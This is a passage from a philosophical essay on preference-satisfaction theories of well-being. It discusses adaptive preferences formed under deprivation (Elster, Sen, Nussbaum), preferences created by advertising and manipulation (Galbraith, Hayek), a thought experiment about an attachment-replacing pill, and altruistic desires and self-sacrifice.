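For bundles of goods, the theorem suggests a way to compare two situations when people prefer whichever one they are used to. Someone who is used to *A* may not want to switch straight to *B*, but might get there by small steps, each of which they would welcome. If no such steps lead back from *B* to *A*, then *B* is in a sense better. The philosopher might start playing the fiddle at weekends, then spend summers in Sweden, then teach only part-time, and prefer each arrangement to the last. If the fiddler would never welcome a similar series of steps back to Oxford, that would be some reason to rank fiddling higher.

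Von Weizsäcker proves a converse theorem that would make this ranking complete. If improvements never go in circles, and what people end up buying at given prices doesn't depend on the preferences they started with, there is a fixed scale on which *B* is higher than *A* exactly when a series of improvements leads from *A* to *B*. But if the two careers are the only options, the career case violates the second condition, because a philosopher will go on choosing philosophy and a fiddler will go on choosing the fiddle. Von Weizsäcker acknowledges that in such cases people may get stuck with something that is better than the nearby alternatives but not the best available.

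Some evidence suggests that preferences often lean towards the status quo. Vanberg raises objections to the theory but notes that most people tend to value options they have chosen before more highly than others. Economists have also found that people who have consumed more of a good in the past tend to want more of it now. This supports the assumption for many consumer goods, but it does not rule out cases like the marriage case, in which people come to regret getting what they wanted.

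The theory also relies on von Weizsäcker's Improvement Axiom, the assumption that people who know their preferences will change still prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, as long as they expect the series not to lead back to its starting point. He considers this assumption weak, and it probably is for someone whose income is rising. But suppose the artist could become a banker gradually, by taking on some commercial work, then a part-time job in finance, and then a full-time one, and would welcome each step when it came. The series does not lead back to its starting point, and the banker would be content at the end. Before starting, however, the artist rates the banker's life at 0.3, and so has a reason to refuse the first step.

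## Preferences formed under deprivation

Von Weizsäcker's theorem relies on people's tendency to like what they are used to. This tendency is more worrying when they are used to hunger, overwork or a violent spouse. If they come to want no more than they have, a theory that measures well-being by preference satisfaction may imply that little is wrong with their lives. Wants that shrink in this way are the standard examples of what philosophers call adaptive preferences.

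Suppose Meena's village council closed the school to girls when she was eleven. At thirty she cannot read, says she has no wish to learn, and spends her evenings singing with friends, which she loves. We can ask whether it is good for her to sing instead of learning to read, whether a literacy worker should take her refusal as final, and whether the fact that she doesn't mind excuses the council. Someone could answer yes to the first two questions and no to the third.

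### Sour grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster gave the problem its best-known form in a chapter of Sen and Williams's 1982 collection, using the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who goes by the fox's preferences has to say that keeping him from the grapes does not make him worse off. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

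On Elster's account, the fox turns against the grapes unintentionally, because wanting what one cannot have is painful and turning against it relieves the pain. Elster contrasts this with character planning, recommended by Stoics and Buddhists, in which a person deliberately sets out to change a desire that is making them miserable. Sour grapes usually make people think less of what is out of reach, as when a man in a less than perfect marriage dwells on the faults of the women who rejected him. The effect often goes too far, so that people want even less than they could get. Character planning usually makes people think more of what they can have, so the same man might cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Elster thinks character planning can make people better off without making them less autonomous.

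Learning can look much like adaptation from the outside. A farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have discovered its advantages or merely resigned himself to it. Elster suggests asking whether the preference would reverse if the labourer moved back. If it would, he has probably adapted, because people do not usually forget what they learned about city life when they leave. This test is only a rough guide, since addictions can also be hard to reverse. Adaptation also differs from getting the facts wrong. Someone who misses a promotion may decide that their superiors fear their ability, which is a mistake about the situation, or that the job was not worth having, which is a change in what they want.

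It is hard to observe how someone came to have a preference, so Elster looks at their options instead. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows they are free not to, then their want was not shaped by a lack of alternatives. If evening classes open and Meena knows she could join but still prefers singing, her preference passes this test. Elster adds that people who want many things they cannot have are probably not in the habit of adapting their wants to their options, which is some reason to trust their other preferences.

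Passing the test rules out only sour grapes. Meena may still have absorbed the idea that reading is not for women. Failing it does not prove much either, because a person with no alternatives may have what they would have chosen anyway. Elster therefore also considers how preferences change when options narrow. People may stop caring about differences between things they can no longer have, but they should not reverse a clear preference. His example is someone who would rather be a free civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, this person comes to prefer being a guard to being free. This reversal suggests that the camp has shaped the preference.

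These tests check whether a preference is autonomous, not whether Meena benefits from singing. Elster accepts that people with adaptive preferences can be thoroughly satisfied.

### Satisfaction and autonomy

Elster asks whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing. Suppose it gave people more goods but made their wants grow even faster. These numbers for total satisfaction fit his assumptions:

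| What people want | Pre-industrial life | Early industrial life | Richer industrial life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial wants | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Industrial wants | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Before industrialisation, people prefer the life they have. Afterwards they would hate to go back, but they also want more than they have. A utilitarian who uses only rankings cannot say which life is better, because people's earlier and later preferences rank the two lives differently. A utilitarian who compares totals has to say that industrialisation made things worse, because satisfaction fell from 10 to 5. Bykvist's rule, under which each self judges only its own life, gives the same result.

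Elster objects to judging a social change only by how satisfied people are if they were content before only because they had adapted to having little. He argues that the smallest loss of welfare cannot always matter more than the largest gain in autonomy. He agrees with Friedrich Engels that pre-industrial life, however cosy, was "not worthy of human beings". If satisfaction were all that mattered, governments could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

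This is a strong objection to preference utilitarianism, which holds that only total preference satisfaction matters, but not to the view that satisfying adaptive preferences benefits people. Elster himself describes people as having more welfare before industrialisation and more autonomy after it, and someone who holds a preference theory of well-being can accept both claims.

Elster also admits a gap in his argument. People may have become frustrated because they expected too much, rather than because their wants had become more autonomous. In a 1949 study of American soldiers, for example, frustration about promotion was higher in the services where promotion was more likely, possibly because frequent promotions had raised unrealistic hopes. A utilitarian could reasonably discount frustration that comes from mistaken beliefs, and it is hard to tell how much frustration would remain.

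### Wanting little

The economist Amartya Sen raises a similar objection about well-being itself in *The Standard of Living* (1985). He argues that people in hopeless circumstances learn to want only what they can get, because wanting more leads to disappointment. They may not want something because they lack hope, rather than because they place no value on it. Meena might think it would be good to read and still never let herself want to. Sen concludes, "The metric of desire does not, therefore, have much fairness".

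The unfairness is easiest to see when two people need the same resources. Suppose a charity can buy either a lamp for Meena, who wants it with a strength of 2, or a second horse for a landowner, who wants it with a strength of 8. If the charity chooses by strength of desire, it will buy the horse.

How far Meena's modest desires make her seem well off despite her poverty depends on how a theory scores whole lives. Suppose her desires have a total strength of 5 and she satisfies them all, while the landowner's have a total strength of 60 and he satisfies 45. She does better by the proportion satisfied, at 100% to 75%, and under antifrustrationism, which counts only frustrations, at 0 to −15. But subtracting frustrations from satisfactions gives her +5 and him +30, because she has less desire to satisfy. Sen's objection is therefore less damaging to Heathwood's kind of theory than it first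 appears, though it still applies if Meena cares intensely about her few pleasures.

Modest wants can also help to keep people deprived. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) treats a household as a group whose members gain by cooperating but have conflicting interests in how to divide what they produce. Other things being equal, a woman who attaches less value to her own well-being will get a worse deal. Some observers report that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, would talk about her family's, and they conclude that the idea of personal welfare does not apply in such societies. Sen replies that illness and undernourishment are bad for her whether or not she thinks in those terms, and that her way of thinking helps to sustain the inequality. He calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's,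 a loss that satisfaction surveys cannot detect because they cover only the living.

Sen assesses well-being by what people manage to do and be, such as being well nourished or appearing in public without shame. He calls these functionings. Possessions are also a poor measure, in his view, because someone who eats more than a neighbour may still be worse nourished because of a parasite or a fast metabolism. A person's capabilities are their abilities to achieve functionings. On this capability approach, Meena is deprived if she has no real opportunity to learn to read, whatever she wants.

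Martha Nussbaum, who turned the capability approach into a list of central capabilities for political purposes, argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. One of her cases is Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. As Nussbaum describes her, Vasanti seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad, but something women had to put up with. Her acceptance did not excuse her husband. She eventually left, and now spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

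Nussbaum's list, like an objective list, does not depend on what each person wants. But a government that provides opportunities without making people use them still relies on people's choices, so adaptation remains a problem. Ingrid Robeyns describes two ways this can happen in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. If a community chooses its own list of important capabilities, people with low aspirations may leave out things they believe they could never have. If a woman doesn't take an opportunity because she wrongly believes it is not meant for her, officials may conclude that she has freely turned it down. Clark (2009), in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being*, also argues that adaptation has serious implications for the capability approach, though people usually cite adaptation as a reason to adopt that approach.

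### How common is adaptation?

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Teaching notes from Pomona College quote Nussbaum's account of it. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked people about their health, and 45.6% of the widowers described theirs as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows, none of whom chose "indifferent". Widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition, so one would have expected them to report worse health than the widowers.

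This striking difference has several possible explanations. The widows may have become so used to poor health that they no longer counted it as illness. They may also have been unwilling to complain to an official or, as the notes suggest, had other priorities. Widows' general deprivation does not show how ill these particular women were. The survey also covered health, not desires, so a widow who said she was well might still have badly wanted more to eat. The figures are therefore a better reason to distrust people's reports of their own condition than to think that deprived people stop wanting things.

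LibreTexts describes a more recent study by Tania Burchardt (2009) that looks at aspirations directly. It uses the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in that year. Among participants who could state goals for their lives, those goals depended on their socio-economic background and experience. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. Burchardt considers such a systematic pattern unjust.

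These teenagers could have stayed in education. If they knew this, those who left would not count as cases of sour grapes under Elster's test. The study suggests that earlier deprivation can affect choices even after the options have widened. But some may have wanted to stay and left because their families needed the money, in which case they had not adapted their preferences.

Clark concluded in 2009 that the available evidence gives the adaptation argument only limited support and can be hard to interpret. The philosopher Serene Khader warns that outsiders may look for a psychological explanation when people simply lack options, overlook a trade-off between goods, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class.

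Khader defines an adaptive preference differently from Elster, as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions which did not support such flourishing, and that we think the person would not have formed in better conditions. This definition covers people who never felt anything like the fox's frustration because they never thought of wanting more. But it relies on an account of flourishing, which a theorist who derives a person's good entirely from their preferences does not have.

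### Making the best of bad options

Harriet Baber, a philosopher who defends preference theories against Nussbaum, thinks that most of the standard examples do not involve distorted preferences. Suppose Vasanti ranks a safe home of her own first, the abusive marriage second and destitution last. If only the last two are available, her best choice is to stay. That choice shows only that she prefers the marriage to destitution. A preference theory already implies that she is badly off, because she is not living the life she most wants, and that giving her a better option would help her.

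Nussbaum also describes women who put up with poor conditions until they took part in a consciousness-raising programme. They then protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum thinks the programme challenged their entrenched preferences. Baber thinks they would have preferred clean water all along and only needed to learn that they could get it.

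Baber's reading fits Vasanti well, since she thought the abuse was bad even while she put up with it. It also fits people who have given up. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes losing a desire from resignation, where a person still wants something but has learned that nothing they do will help, or that their wishes do not matter. A resigned person may not complain, but their desire is still frustrated, so a preference theory can count that frustration.

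Meena is a harder case, because she sincerely does not want to read. Baber holds that people who have acquired a taste for a life like hers are usually better off getting what they now want. To explain why they may still be badly off, she also counts nearby possible preferences, those they could easily have had. On this account, people benefit from circumstances that would let them satisfy a wide range of such preferences. Meena could easily have come to want to read letters, newspapers or contracts, but her illiteracy would prevent her from reading them. She is therefore worse off than a literate neighbour who enjoys singing just as much. This account captures much of what Sen wanted from capabilities without claiming that reading is good for people regardless of what anyone might want.

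But Meena does not have these preferences. Railton's objection to goods that do not engage a person seems to apply to her as much as to Henry and his insects. A defender could answer that she benefits from being able to satisfy wants she may later acquire, but this is less convincing if she never acquires them.

Baber's account also needs a way to tell which possible preferences are nearby. A landowner could easily have wanted a yacht, but being unable to have one hardly makes him deprived. The more completely a society keeps women from reading, the less easily a woman like Meena could come to want to read, so the worst deprivation might be the hardest to detect. Baber could avoid this problem by asking what Meena would have wanted if the school had stayed open, but she would need to explain why that comparison is the right one.

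### Is adaptation itself the problem?

Suppose a runner loses a leg in an accident and is miserable for a year. He then takes up rowing, comes to love it, and stops wishing he could run. His preferences have adapted to his options just as Meena's have, but most people would be glad for him. Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if the usual examples are problematic, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive, but he takes no position on whether the examples are problematic.

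Breakey argues that adapting can be sensible because desires that people cannot fulfil bring disappointment, anxiety and discomfort, and compete with desires that they could fulfil. Stoics and Epicureans built much of their ethics on this idea, so he calls this Hellenistic adaptation. He thinks it differs from what the fox does, because the fox adopts a belief about the grapes without evidence, whereas a person can stop wanting something without thinking any less of it. Even Nussbaum agrees that people are better off for having given up the childhood wish to fly.

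Elster could reply that he objects only to adaptation that people do not choose. But many ordinary cases fall between the fox and the Stoic. Breakey mentions people who tell themselves to grow up, or who burn old photographs after a relationship ends. They have not systematically planned their characters, but they are not passive either, and it is hard to see why their new preferences should count for less than a Stoic's.

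If the runner and Meena adapted in the same way, the difference between them is probably that the runner had bad luck, while the council wronged Meena. If a drunk driver had caused the runner to lose his leg, the driver could not excuse himself by pointing out that the runner has come to love rowing. We can see this without finding fault with the runner's preference. Likewise, Meena's contentment does not excuse the council, even if singing is the best thing for her and everyone ought to respect her choice.

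Breakey also discusses Donald Bruckner's test, which counts an adaptive preference as rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. The runner would presumably endorse his love of rowing. Meena might also endorse her lack of interest in reading if she reflects on it using what the village taught her about women. Her endorsement would be a good reason not to force her into a class, but poor evidence that growing up without a school did her no harm.

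### Before and after

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, appeals to transformative experiences to argue that a preference can be bad to acquire and still be worth satisfying later. Before such an experience, people may be better off taking a path that would not give them the adaptive preference. Once they have acquired it, though, what they now prefer can become better for them than what they would have preferred otherwise. Terlazzo argues that this holds on most widely defended accounts of well-being.

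Suppose that when Meena was eleven, a life with schooling would have been worth 20 to her and a life without it 12, each judged by the preferences she would have had in it. Closing the school therefore left her 8 worse off. At thirty, given the preferences she now has, an evening of singing is worth 7 and an evening in class 3. A preference theorist can condemn the council because it was bad for Meena to become someone who does not want to read, and still accept that singing is now good for her.

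This does not mean that the literacy worker should leave her alone. If a year of classes would make her love reading and raise the value of evenings in class to 15, she again faces a choice that would change her preferences. Her new love of reading would count in favour of the classes on the proactive view but not on the reactive view.

### Preferences that injustice caused

David Enoch proposes that a preference loses its authority when injustice caused it. A preference has authority, in this sense, when the fact that a person has it gives others a reason to go along with it. The proposal explains why Meena's lack of interest in reading seems suspect and the runner's love of rowing does not, even if both people adapted in exactly the same way.

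The proposal needs some limits, because it cannot be enough that injustice played some part in causing a preference. Breakey describes Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. She is now free of them and loves the game, and it would be a real loss to her if anyone stopped her from playing. Vasanti's work with battered women presumably owes something to the abuse she suffered, and nobody would respect it less for that.

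Oppressed people may also be wronged a second time if others ignore what they say they want. One way to reduce this risk is to ask who is appealing to the preference. The council cannot defend the closure by saying that Meena is not interested in reading, because it helped to make her uninterested. The literacy worker had no part in that, but must still accept her refusal. Meena's preference can therefore limit what others may do to her even though it does not justify what the council did. This concerns the authority of her preference, and leaves open how much she benefits from getting what she wants.

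Some theorists would judge Meena's well-being by what she would want if she had formed her desires autonomously. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that it is a mistake to replace or erase adaptive attitudes. If the theorist replaces Meena's preferences with those of an educated Meena who reads novels and finds the village songs dull, the theory will imply that novels are good for her and that singing does little for her. This is hard to believe of someone who loves to sing and cannot read. If the theorist only erases her adaptive preferences, fewer things can benefit her, and singing no longer counts as good for her even though the council has already taken away her schooling.

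Lemaire also argues that a theory based on people's actual attitudes can explain why their well-being should not depend only on the adaptive ones. Meena may not want to read for its own sake, but she may hate being cheated by the moneylender and want to know what her son's letters say without asking a neighbour. If learning to read would help with these things, it would be good for her as a means, and we can conclude this without correcting her preferences. This is the simplest reply to Sen, and it probably covers most real cases, since few people adapt to every part of a hard life. It fails when someone has no desire that the missing thing would serve. A preference theorist then has to count possible preferences, as Baber does, or accept that the person is not badly off in that respect, though someone may still have wronged them.

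In practice, it is often hard to tell which kind of case one faces. According to LibreTexts, Khader advises development workers who suspect an adaptive preference to first talk with the people concerned about how it affects their basic flourishing, and then look with them for a strategy for change. In Meena's village, a worker might find that she thinks she is too old to learn, that her husband objects, or that the class clashes with the singing. Each of these obstacles calls for a different response, and none is a simple lack of interest. If she still says no once they are gone, the worker should probably accept her answer, but the council would continue to owe the village's girls a school.

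## Preferences produced by manipulation and advertising

Unlike the council that closed Meena's school, advertisers, propagandists and some parents try to change what people want. They can succeed even with people who are well fed and have plenty of options. A preference theorist has to decide whether the preferences they produce count like any others.

### Two ways to satisfy a preference

People can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. If Ann has a banana but would prefer an apple, we can find her an apple or get her to prefer bananas. Preference utilitarianism is neutral between the two, as Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*.

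Zinke thinks it is sometimes right to change a person's preferences instead of trying to satisfy them. Suppose Ann is a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents can't make her a pop star, but they can encourage an interest in painting or sport. Years later, Ann and Ben are planning their honeymoon. She wants to go to the mountains and he wants to go to the sea. They can afford only one trip and want to take it together, so they can't both go where they want unless one of them changes their preference.

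Ann may also prefer that nobody interfere with her ambitions. Zinke replies that a utilitarian can change that preference first, and then her ambitions. This reply assumes that a preference stops counting once somebody has removed it. If Ann's earlier preference against interference still counts, changing her ambitions frustrates it, although enough new satisfaction could outweigh the frustration.

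But the same reasoning recommends far more drastic changes. Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes them want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, they will passionately want it to be even. Anyone who cares only about total preference satisfaction should connect everyone to the machine. Forrester (2024) describes a similar device in *The Desire Machine* and adds that its users would lose all motivation to act, because they would approve of everything that happened. Desire theorists have an answer to the machine that feeds people pleasant illusions, but that answer does not work against a machine that actually satisfies all its users' desires.

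Zinke suggests a rule that would avoid the machine, which is to satisfy people's existing preferences and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. But she doubts that a pure preference utilitarian can justify this rule. If satisfied preferences are all that matters, there is no reason to start with existing ones. The natural reasons for doing so, such as respect for autonomy, depend on valuing something other than satisfaction. The rule also does not cover how someone's preferences are changed, so it does not distinguish between encouraging Ann to paint and hypnotising her.

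A better standard is hard to find within a person's own desires. Forrester notes that if we judge a change by the desires someone had beforehand, almost every change looks like a mistake, including a child's giving up the hope of becoming an astronaut. If we judge it by the desires they have afterwards, the best desires to acquire are those the world already satisfies, which are the ones the machine gives people. Forrester proposes that satisfying a desire benefits a person more when its object is more worth wanting. People in the machine would want every injustice that occurs, but satisfying those desires would do them little good. He accepts that this gives up the idea that a person's good depends only on what they want.

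### Wants that firms create

A firm that advertises a new product and then sells it uses both of Zinke's methods, since it first changes what people want and then supplies it. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought this undermined the usual case for producing more. In "The Dependence Effect" (1958), a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, he wrote, "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants."

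Galbraith imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. If the demons come on their own, it makes sense to find him what he wants. But if the man bred the demons himself, and satisfying them only makes them try harder, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith also compares economists who ignore advertising to a humanitarian who collects money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full.

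He thinks production creates wants in two ways. People see what their neighbours have and want it too, and firms create wants through advertising, on which they spent about $110 billion in 1987, according to a later edition of the book. He concludes that we cannot assume people are better off when production is higher, because they may just have more wants to satisfy.

This conclusion depends on whether creating a desire in someone and then satisfying it benefits them. Suppose an advertisement gives someone a desire of strength 5 for a new breakfast cereal, and they buy it. If we add up satisfactions, they have gained 5, and Galbraith has given no reason to deny it. On the reactive view, there is no benefit in creating desires in order to satisfy them, so the buyer is no better off than before, and the farmers and factory workers who produced the cereal could have spent their time on something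 people already wanted.

The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that Galbraith's argument would imply that almost everything people care about is unimportant. Hayek argued that our only innate wants are probably for food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to want the rest from other people. Nobody wanted novels, for example, before someone had written one. Schools try to give children a taste for literature, and even employ writers to do it, but Hayek thought it absurd to infer that a pupil's love of poetry has no value because a teacher produced it.

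Hayek is right that a preference can come from other people and still matter, since excluding every preference with a social origin would leave very little to count. But some origins might still disqualify a preference, and his example is less damaging to Galbraith than it looks. Schools usually defend poetry lessons by saying that poetry is worth wanting, not that pupils want it once they have had the lessons. Galbraith could therefore agree that literature is valuable while denying that its value comes from the demand writers have created. A pure preference theorist cannot easily defend the lessons as schools do.

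Hayek also denies that firms control what people want. He argues that each firm competes with many others, and that people pay more attention to their friends' example than to any one advertiser. He concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want. So their dispute is partly empirical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence in 1997 that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its power. This evidence supports Hayek about ordinary advertising, but leaves open how to assess the influences that do work.

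### What could disqualify an influence?

Philosophers have proposed many tests for distinguishing manipulation from acceptable influence. These tests do not by themselves settle whether satisfying the resulting preference is good for the person who has it. It may have been wrong to hypnotise a woman into wanting *The Song of Roland*, and still be good for her to have the book now that she wants it. But if some influences do produce preferences that should not count towards well-being, the tests may help identify what those influences have in common.

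One proposal is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. A subliminal message that made people buy a drink without their noticing would be a clear example, though such messages probably don't have this effect. In the 1980s, Arrington argued in *Advertising and Behavior Control* that advertising does not often violate people's autonomy. Crisp disagreed in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, arguing that persuasive advertising manipulates people without their knowledge and gives them no opportunity to decide whether to have the desires it creates.

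Taken strictly, this test misses nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice and think about. If it is read loosely to cover any influence other than argument, it rules out graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. It also excludes preferences that seem genuine. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes Hansel, who is too easily distracted at work and conditions himself to want to work while he is there. The conditioning does not appeal to his reason, but he chose it for a good reason, and it would be strange to deny that the resulting motivation is his own.

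Deception is a better sign that something is wrong with a preference. Cigarette advertisements that associated smoking with a vigorous cowboy misled people about what they were buying. When a desire depends on a false belief, the corrected view already excludes it, whoever caused the mistake. But suppose a mother falsely tells her son that his grandfather was a great violinist, so he takes up the violin. Twenty years later he learns the truth and loves playing as much as ever. The lie explains how he came to want to play, but his desire no longer depends on it, so it is hard to see why it should make playing any less good for him.

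What an influencer stands to gain is relevant, but it doesn't settle whether the influence is manipulative. Firms advertise to make money, and they can profit from a desire whether or not it suits the person who acquires it, which is a good reason to be wary of them. But piano teachers also make money from the tastes they encourage, and a sincere cult leader may gain nothing. It is even possible to manipulate someone entirely for that person's benefit. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop Tonya from going back to an abusive partner she had already decided to leave. The tactic may be justified, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulation.

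What the influencer stands to gain matters more when we ask who can appeal to the preference. The council could not use Meena's lack of interest in reading to excuse closing the school. Likewise, a firm that has spent millions making people want a product cannot cite that desire as independent evidence that the product is good for them. This is probably the most defensible part of Galbraith's argument, and it is consistent with some customers benefiting from the product.

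A more promising test is whether the person rejects the influence. Hansel asked for his conditioning, whereas Ann does not want anyone to interfere with her ambition. But people object to many changes that turn out well. Someone who dreads becoming a person who enjoys gardening is not necessarily worse off when a patient friend wins them over.

We could instead ask whether people would reject the preference if they learned how they got it. This is close to Arrington's view, as teaching notes on his paper explain it, that a desire is autonomous if the person identifies with it, accepts it as their own and is glad to have it. A man who learns that an advertisement made him fond of a certain beer may shrug and order another, while someone else may be disgusted and switch brands. It seems sensible to treat the two differently. The test works much less well for thorough manipulation, because a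 manipulator who can change what people want can also make them glad of the change. Zinke's machine would do this automatically, because its users would want whatever is true, including that the machine changed their preferences.

Connie Rosati's idea that what is good for a person must suit them suggests a gap in this test. Someone who has been hypnotized or indoctrinated may match a supposed good only because others have made them fit it. Their enthusiasm afterwards shows that the change worked, but it doesn't show that the good suited them beforehand. This objection applies only if there is already a person whom the good could fail to suit, which is easy to establish for an adult with settled commitments but much harder for a small child.

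### A pill that replaces a happy person's attachments

In the clearest case, nobody lies or profits, and the person would be happy with or without the change. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts Arneson's example of a pill that would replace a man's marriage, friendships and mountain biking with happy reading about science. It stipulates that the man, whom we can call Leo, is already thriving and does not want to take the pill. Suppose his life will be worth 80 to him if he refuses and 100 if he takes it, after subtracting the frustration of everything he now wants. His beliefs will be accurate either way, and he will never want to undo the change. Would it be better for Leo if someone slipped the pill into his coffee?

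The first argument for yes is that people often misjudge what is good for them because they give too little weight to how they will feel later. Someone may resist moving to a new city and be very glad a year later that their partner insisted. Leo would also be glad. There is no special reason to think his present attachments are the right ones for him, since they came from his upbringing and the people he happened to meet. If he had started out as a contented reader of science, he would have been just as horrified by a pill that gave him a spouse and a mountain bike. Refusing to count the extra 20 seems to favour whichever attachments came first.

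The essay's best reply is that Leo is not neglecting his future self. Someone who spends everything at thirty ignores desires they will have at seventy, whereas Leo will have desires that favour the pill only if he takes it. Forcing the pill on him overrides everything he cares about at the time. The essay appeals to the "Platinum Rule" of treating others as they would have us treat them. We follow this rule throughout Leo's life if we leave him alone, but break it at least once if we drug him. He may still take the pill if he cares more about his satisfaction than about his spouse and friends, because that would be his own preference.

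Other objections to drugging Leo leave the main question open. A utilitarian can point out that people who override others' consent usually make things worse and destroy trust. The essay agrees that these are good practical reasons, but they don't explain why the pill would be bad *for Leo* if everything went as planned. Arneson considered whether the two lives might be impossible to compare, in which case we should be neither glad nor sad if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident. The essay objects that we would then have no reason, for the friend's sake, to prevent the accident. Forrester's claim that some things are more worth wanting than others doesn't help either, because Leo would be learning about the world, which most lists of goods include, and the gain could be large enough to make up for any difference in worth.

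The essay's reply gives a strong reason not to drug Leo, but it is less clear that it shows his life would go worse if someone did. Once he has taken the pill, his love of science is as real as his love of his spouse used to be, and a friend who buys him a book on beetles does him good. Suppose instead that a cult recruited Leo when he was nineteen, and he is now happily devoted to it. If his existing attachments settle what is good for him, they are as strong a reason against giving him a pill that would free him from the cult as they are against drugging the married Leo. To treat the two cases differently, we have to disqualify the cult's influence, and none of the tests above does that reliably on its own. Rosati's idea helps a little, since the cult had already made Leo fit its own purposes, but the pill would also make him fit someone else's purposes.

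### Why education is different

Teachers also change what people want without asking first. They use praise, repetition and catchy songs as well as arguments, they get paid for it, and many of their pupils object. If it were always wrong to change people's preferences without their prior consent, most education would be as bad as slipping Leo the pill.

One difference is that young children have few settled commitments for a teacher to override. A six-year-old can learn to love poems without giving up a marriage. Children will also pick up tastes whether or not anybody teaches them, but this does not justify every attempt to shape their tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a crowded train. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that does not entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival late for the interview.

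Some people hope to avoid imposing anything on children by encouraging only the desires that are really the children's own. *Freedom and Influence in Formative Education* argues that innate tendencies cannot show which desires those are. It proposes that a desire is a person's own when they have first-person authority over it, which roughly means that they can make up their own mind about whether to keep it. On this account, a desire that comes from education can be a person's own. For example, a pupil who acquires a love of poetry at school can later decide that most poems are tedious and stop reading them.

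This explains much of the difference between teaching and indoctrination, which aims to prevent people from reconsidering. It also suggests that most advertising is fairly harmless, since people can easily stop liking a breakfast cereal. It does not explain what is wrong with drugging Leo, who might still be able to reconsider his love of science but find no reason to give it up. We also need the fact that the pill destroys commitments he already has and wants to keep.

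Someone who counts only satisfaction also cannot give independent weight to people's ability to reconsider their preferences. One school might teach children to question their tastes, while another gives them an unshakeable love of collecting pebbles. If the first school's pupils end up less satisfied, a preference utilitarian has to recommend the second school, unless the first school's pupils do enough for other people to make up the difference.

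## Preferences about other people: altruism, envy and malice

Several of the attachments the pill would take from Leo are partly desires about other people. He wants his spouse to be healthy and his friends to succeed, and he might go on wanting this even if he never saw them again. It is unclear whether satisfying such a desire always makes Leo better off, or whether a utilitarian who has already counted what his friends want for themselves should also count what Leo wants for them. The same questions arise when people wish others harm.

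### The stranger on the train

Parfit's stranger, who recovers from an illness without Parfit ever hearing of it, is a standard example of the scope problem. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, says the problem is that many sensible desires seem to have nothing to do with the well-being of the person who has them. For example, someone who wants the war in Ukraine to end may live far away and know nobody there. If the war ends, they get what they wanted, but it is hard to believe that their own life has gone better.

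The conditions some theories place on satisfaction do not remove the problem. Suppose Parfit keeps hoping for years and then gets a letter saying that the stranger has recovered. The letter may cheer him up, but the recovery itself still seems good for the stranger and not for him. Correcting his preferences doesn't help either, since well-informed people also wish others well.

Altruistic desires are a problem for preference-satisfaction theories even when they are about something the person does. The philosopher Mark Overvold argued in 1980 that if whatever people most want is best for them, nobody can sacrifice their own interests. In his example, a man wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college, but his only real asset is a life insurance policy. After careful thought, he kills himself and makes it look like an accident, and his sons go on to lead happy lives.

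A sacrifice has to be voluntary and informed, and it has to leave the person worse off than they could have been. The father acts voluntarily, so he does what he most wants, and he knows all the relevant facts, so he would want the same thing if he were fully informed. A theory that ranks lives by informed preference therefore implies that he does what is best for himself and makes no sacrifice. Brandt, whose theory was Overvold's main target, came to accept the objection.

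Overvold proposed counting a desire only if its object logically could not obtain unless the person existed at the time. The sons can graduate even if their father is no longer alive, so his desire that they graduate does not count towards his well-being. But this restriction still counts too many desires. Someone may want above all to do their duty, and do it even though it harms them terribly. People have to exist to do their duty, so the restriction counts this desire, and the theory again implies that they have sacrificed nothing.

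Heathwood (2011) argues in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* that the restriction also leaves out too much. If a fan's greatest wish tonight is for their team to win, and it does, the evening has gone well for the fan in at least that respect. But the restriction excludes this wish, because the team could have won without the fan.

### How an unrestricted theory allows sacrifice

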